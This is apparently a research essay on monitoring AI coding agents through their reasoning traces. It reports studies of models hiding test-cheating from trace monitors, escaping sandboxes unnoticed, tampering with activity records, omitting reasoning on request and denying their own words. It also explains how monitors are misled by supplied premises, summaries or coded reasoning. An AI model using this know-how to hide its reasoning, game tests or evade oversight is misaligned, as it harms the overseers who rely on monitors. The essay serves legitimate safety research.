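Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, in behaviours such as complying with harmful requests or preferring risky choices. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly ignored the principles and wrote justifications for doing so. In one trace, it reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

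A monitor of the same size correctly flagged some of these answers when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved them when it also read the trace. The number of these mistakes grew during training in all five settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases.

The misbehaving model wrote the excuse in that experiment, but a monitor that reconstructs premises charitably could also write one by adding P2 to the agent's argument.

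Yeadon and colleagues' work suggests that a supplied statement can strongly affect a monitor's verdict. They took solutions with wrong answers and told seven monitors that those answers were correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer solutions than when they received the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they received no answer. Monitors had found the exact first error on their own in 177 cases, but they passed 98 of those solutions when told the answer was correct. Better monitors were also vulnerable. Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83% to 19%.

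P2 might have a similar effect if the monitor's notes stated it as a fact. A monitor could guard against this by recording a verdict on the action before generating any premises. This helps only if the first verdict stays on file, because the monitor may change its verdict for bad reasons. Yeadon and colleagues tested monitors that had correctly flagged flawed reasoning. The monitors withdrew these flags more often, by 19 percentage points, after learning that the final answer was right than after simply being invited to reconsider. A safer rule is to let an innocent premise cancel an alarm only after somebody has checked the premise.

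### Finding the monitor's own assumptions

The opposite error is to attribute to the agent a premise that the monitor supplied. A monitor that expects coding agents to care about appearances can read P3 into every skipped test.

Yeadon and colleagues produced something similar by giving monitors 50 sound solutions along with a wrong answer described as correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a particular step in the reasoning as wrong, not just the conclusion. The wrong answer gave the monitors a reason to expect an error, and they reported errors in sound reasoning. An overseer might well trust such a specific diagnosis more than a vague one.

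A second monitor may miss the mistake if it makes the same assumptions as the first. A better test is to run the monitor on some agents known to rely on P2 and others known to rely on P3. If it reports P3 for 30% of each group, those reports don't help identify which premise an agent used. The monitor should also have to cite words or earlier actions that favour P3 over P2, and report both premises if it finds none.

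### An experiment to measure the benefit

A direct comparison would need traces where researchers know whether the agent misbehaved and which premise it relied on. Duzan and Cooper Stickland suggest testing monitors on models trained to misbehave, because a model prompted to misbehave is only following instructions. Researchers could train some coding agents to value a passing build over correct software, and others to hold a false belief about the release rules. Rerunning the agents with changed facts would show whether the training had worked. The test set should also include traces from honest agents with sound assumptions, traces that contain cover stories, and traces that omit the decisive step.

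The same language model would then monitor every trace under five conditions:

1. It reads the trace and the actions once.
2. It reads them repeatedly, using as much computing as reconstruction would.
3. It reads them with premises recovered from another agent's trace that ended in the same action.
4. It reads them with premises recovered from this trace.
5. It reads them with the premise that the agent relied on.

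The difference between the fourth condition and the first is the total benefit, but part of it could come from extra computing, which the second condition measures. The third tests whether the premises have to fit the particular trace. If borrowed premises work just as well, a fixed checklist for skipped tests would need less computing. Researchers should probably run the fifth condition first, because it shows how much a perfect premise-finder could achieve, and there is no point in building one if even the true premise doesn't help the monitor.

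The researchers should adjust each monitor so that it raises false alarms on the same share of good traces, say 1%, and then compare how many bad traces each one catches. Otherwise reconstruction could seem to help only because it leads the monitor to flag more traces. They should also record how long human reviewers take to confirm or dismiss each alarm.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% of bad traces caught, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need about 390 bad traces in each of two separate groups. Giving both monitors the same traces would reduce that number. If 20 in 10,000 traces are bad, finding 390 would take almost 200,000 ordinary traces, so researchers would have to create most of the bad ones and then adjust the results to realistic proportions.

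Li and colleagues' distinction between monitorability and faithfulness also applies to recovered premises. Researchers should therefore count separately how often the monitor catches a bad trace and how often it identifies the premise that the agent used. A monitor might flag the skipped tests for the wrong reason, which would be enough to stop the release but could lead the developer to correct the wrong fault. Researchers should also report the results for honest mistakes, cover stories and missing steps separately, because any average would depend on how many of each they included.

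## What if the trace is hidden, summarised or shaped by training?

So far, the overseer has been able to read the coding agent's three sentences about the skipped tests as the agent wrote them. Many overseers would instead get an encrypted block or another model's summary, and even the original wording depends on what the agent's training rewarded.

### Who can read the trace

The company that runs a model can read its raw trace, but what others can read depends on the provider. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries, and the four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, returned the reasoning itself. A hobbyist using DeepSeek could therefore audit more of an agent's reasoning than a bank using GPT-5.4. Newer models have come out since, but the study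 describes encryption as increasingly common.

A few outsiders have better access. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works closely with OpenAI, reads the raw traces of frontier models, according to an August 2026 article in 凤凰网. AISI also examines reasoning text in some of its pre-release tests.

An overseer who receives the trace only as ciphertext has to rely on the agent's actions and final message. That is a serious loss, because final answers in Young's experiment mentioned the planted hints far less often than traces did.

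### Premises that the summariser added

A summary protects the provider's raw traces and still gives the customer something to read. However, Panfilov and co-authors (2026), cited in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, found that such summaries can be unfaithful to the reasoning they summarise.

This is a particular problem for anyone looking for unstated premises. Suppose, to vary the invented case, that the agent's raw trace reads:

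> Two red, both dates. Noon. Skip them, nobody checks dates on this one.

The provider's summariser turns this into:

> The agent weighed the failing tests against the deadline and skipped them because they were not critical.

The agent remarked on whether anyone would notice wrong dates, which is close to P3, the premise that the user cares more about the green light than about correct dates. The summary is about whether the tests matter. A premise-finder reading the summary will probably supply something like "these tests don't protect anything important", which an engineer could check and might confirm. Nothing in the raw trace suggests that the agent had thought about whether the tests were important.

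The summariser is a language model, and it is likely to fill gaps in the argument as it shortens the text. In effect, it reconstructs the argument where the overseer can't see it, and the premise-finder then reconstructs the result. The labels in *TRACE* wouldn't reveal this, because a premise in the summary would count as stated even if the summariser added it. A record based on summaries needs a further label for text that may not be in the original trace.

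Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents rely on P3 and 20 of them write it down. If a summariser drops three-quarters of those mentions, the overseer sees only five of them.

The provider could measure both errors by running the same premise-finder on raw traces and on their summaries, then counting the premises found in only one. Outside evaluators with access to both could do the same. Customers can only approximate this test. They could take raw traces from an open-weight model, have several other models summarise them, and see which premises change with the summariser. This would show how far summarisers can distort a premise-finder's results, but not how often a particular provider's summariser does.

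### How training changes what a model writes

Training can also make raw traces less legible or less complete. Developers often reward short reasoning because it costs less to run. To test the effect, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a penalty for longer reasoning when its answers were correct. A language model then scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined. After 200 training steps, the average score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480 on hard science questions and from 3.869 to 3.628 on competition mathematics.

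These losses are modest, but an agent can skip two tests without stating what the user would tolerate, so a premise like P3 is presumably among the first things it omits when it has to keep its trace short.

Grading the trace for good behaviour can do more damage. Baker and co-authors warned in 2025 that a model rewarded for traces that look good to a monitor may keep misbehaving but remove the evidence from its traces. Schulz cites their work among the demonstrations that models might learn to obfuscate their reasoning under realistic circumstances.

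Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write programs that passed visible tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. They then selected a version that often failed a second, hidden set of tests and concealed this in its trace. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the programs that had passed by cheating. If the coding agent had gone through similar training, it might have stopped writing "nobody checks dates" but kept skipping the tests. A charitable premise-finder would then supply P2, that the tests are faulty, as the missing premise.

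A trace that is left alone can also become hard to read. According to 凤凰网, Schoen found that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became much more common in traces during training. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to pin down. "Craft" often seems to mean composing the answer that the user will see. Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training requires traces to be in standard English.

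A premise-finder would have to translate such a trace before looking for gaps in it, and the translation can add premises, as a summary can. Asking the model may not help, because when somebody asks in the chat why it kept writing "illusions", it replies that it never used the word.

### A reward for stating premises

Developers could try to prevent the gaps by rewarding agents for stating their premises. For example, a grader could list the premises each decision needs and give the agent a point for each one it has written down. Before skipping the tests, the agent would have to write P1, that a skipped test counts as a pass, and then something to show that skipping them is acceptable.

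Writing out its premises could improve an agent's reasoning. An agent that has just written "the tests are faulty" may notice that it never opened the tests, and then read them.

This training could also teach the agent which premises earn points. P2 and P3 fill the gap equally well, but P3 would alarm a reviewer. If any other part of training discourages alarming text, the agent will learn to write P2 before every skip, regardless of the state of the tests. The overseer would then be worse off than before, because a visible gap at least shows where to ask a question.

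How the agent handles sound tests might show which of these has happened, though the wording of its traces won't. Suppose that before the new reward, the agent wrote P2 in 5% of its traces and skipped 40 of 100 sound tests. If it now writes P2 in 95% of its traces and still skips 38 tests, the training has changed little except the text. If it skips only 10, stating the premise has probably made the agent check it.

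### Evidence that training can help

The best evidence for optimism is the main experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Anwar and colleagues wanted traces that contain more information about what the model goes on to do, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. Earlier attempts to reward monitor accuracy directly had brought limited and inconsistent gains, and a reward that depends on a monitor could also train the model to evade that particular monitor.

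Their method samples several traces and outputs for the same prompt, then asks how much likelier each output is after its own trace than after the average trace in the group:

reward for trace i = [log P(output i | prompt, trace i) − log(average over all k of P(output i | prompt, trace k))] ÷ length of output i

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the output's own trace rather than another wouldn't help anyone predict it.

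The training has two refinements. It concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model can't score well just by improving the ones that are already clear. It also penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given trace move too far from what the original model would have produced. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which, say, a comma meant "cheat".

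The table shows what happened to the small model that had learned to hide its cheating.

| Version of the model | Cheating programs caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Trained with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version trained with the penalty also solved the most problems honestly, at 48.6%. When Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded the model for every word-piece in its trace, it wrote traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. The premise reward could fail in the same way, since a trace can become much fuller and remain almost useless to a monitor.

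Training also reversed some of the damage from compression. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B regained 56.3% of the lost score, which would take it from 3.480 to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it regained only 23.6% of the lost score. In models that nobody had deliberately degraded, the method made unsafe behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks.

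These results show that a loss of monitorability needn't be permanent, but the monitor still missed more than six in ten of the cheating programs. The cheating model was also small, and the researchers had made it deceptive by a known method. That kind of fault is easier to repair than one that develops unnoticed in a frontier model. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace.

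A trace that includes P2 and a trace that includes P3 both predict that the agent will skip the tests. If the output is only that decision, the two traces earn the same reward, so the method gives the agent no reason to write the premise it relied on.

The paper also distinguishes two ways a trace can become more informative. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy. In *replacement*, it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. For example, replacement occurs when an agent that used to skip failing tests starts repairing them and explaining the repairs. The agent has improved, but its developer won't learn why it used to skip the tests.

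### What AISI reported in December 2026

It is unclear whether such training will keep up with other changes in the models. In May 2026, AISI described how the foundations of oversight were likely to weaken without effective intervention. On 2 December it followed up with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report by Taylor and colleagues.

One set of tests checked whether models can leave chosen material out of their reasoning when told to. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their inability to do this as a safeguard. By December, 凤凰网 reports, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this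 control.

AISI's models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often a model would omit something without being told to. But a model that can keep a topic out of several pages could easily keep P3 out of the skipped-tests trace, which is three sentences long.

Overseers who can't see the trace, such as customers who receive encrypted reasoning, have to rely on monitoring the model's actions. AISI tested this by having models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the episodes in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16%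 overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but recent models evade this kind of monitoring more often than their predecessors did.

AISI also looked at whether models think they are being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An overseer would want to recover this assumption, because an agent might leave the date tests on only when it thinks somebody is grading it. Here the model usually put the thought into words, but that doesn't show that it acted on it.

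cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to a used assumption. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internals review transcripts of its own behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The transcripts differ from AISI's, so the gap between 96% and 43% doesn't measure how often the thought had no effect. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

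This undermines the experiments in which an overseer changes the facts and reruns the task. Gema and colleagues could exclude the traces that showed suspicion because there were few. If 96% of traces showed suspicion, the same rule would leave four runs in every hundred. Announcing the audit would not help either, since OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

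OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

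Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. An overseer who counts suspicious premises would find it hard to tell these trends apart, because the count would fall if fewer agents relied on P3 or if agents still relied on it but stopped writing it down.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The more thinking a model does without writing it down, the less these methods have to work with. AISI's 40-minute estimate for GPT-6 Astra covered only mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Based on models up to April 2026, the same group had forecast that this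 length would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

This trend will be hard to stop. Pachocki and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without a trace as their basic ability to predict text improves, and developers are unlikely to give up that improvement.

Schulz's safety case depends on both monitoring and the model being unable to do the dangerous thing without reasoning in its trace. A long project such as building a weapon may continue to require that reasoning, but skipping two tests never did, because it takes one command and hardly any thought. Premises behind small decisions will therefore disappear from traces sooner than plans for large projects.

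Future models may also reason in internal states, which Schulz calls "neuralese", instead of in words. Coconut is an early design of this kind. A model could also write ordinary-looking text with a second meaning hidden in it. Schulz suggests that another system might translate such reasoning into something readable.

A translation would need at least as much checking as a summary. Giving the translated trace to the model and seeing whether it takes the same action could miss errors. For example, a translation that replaced P3 with P2 would pass, because the agent skips the tests under either premise.

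If no trace is readable, a premise-finder can still use the task, the action and the final message. It could propose P1, P2 and P3 from the fact that an agent skipped two failing tests before a deadline. The agent's three-sentence trace did little to distinguish P2 from P3, so losing it matters little for this decision. Losing a trace that mentioned the leap-year error or the remark that nobody checks dates would matter much more.

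The overseer would then have to tell the candidate premises apart by what the agent does, and staged cases are becoming less reliable for this. Records of ordinary work may be better evidence. Engineers could go back through past releases, find the tests the agent skipped, and establish which were sound. The agent had less reason to think it was being tested then, and the results don't depend on its account of itself. The records have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.
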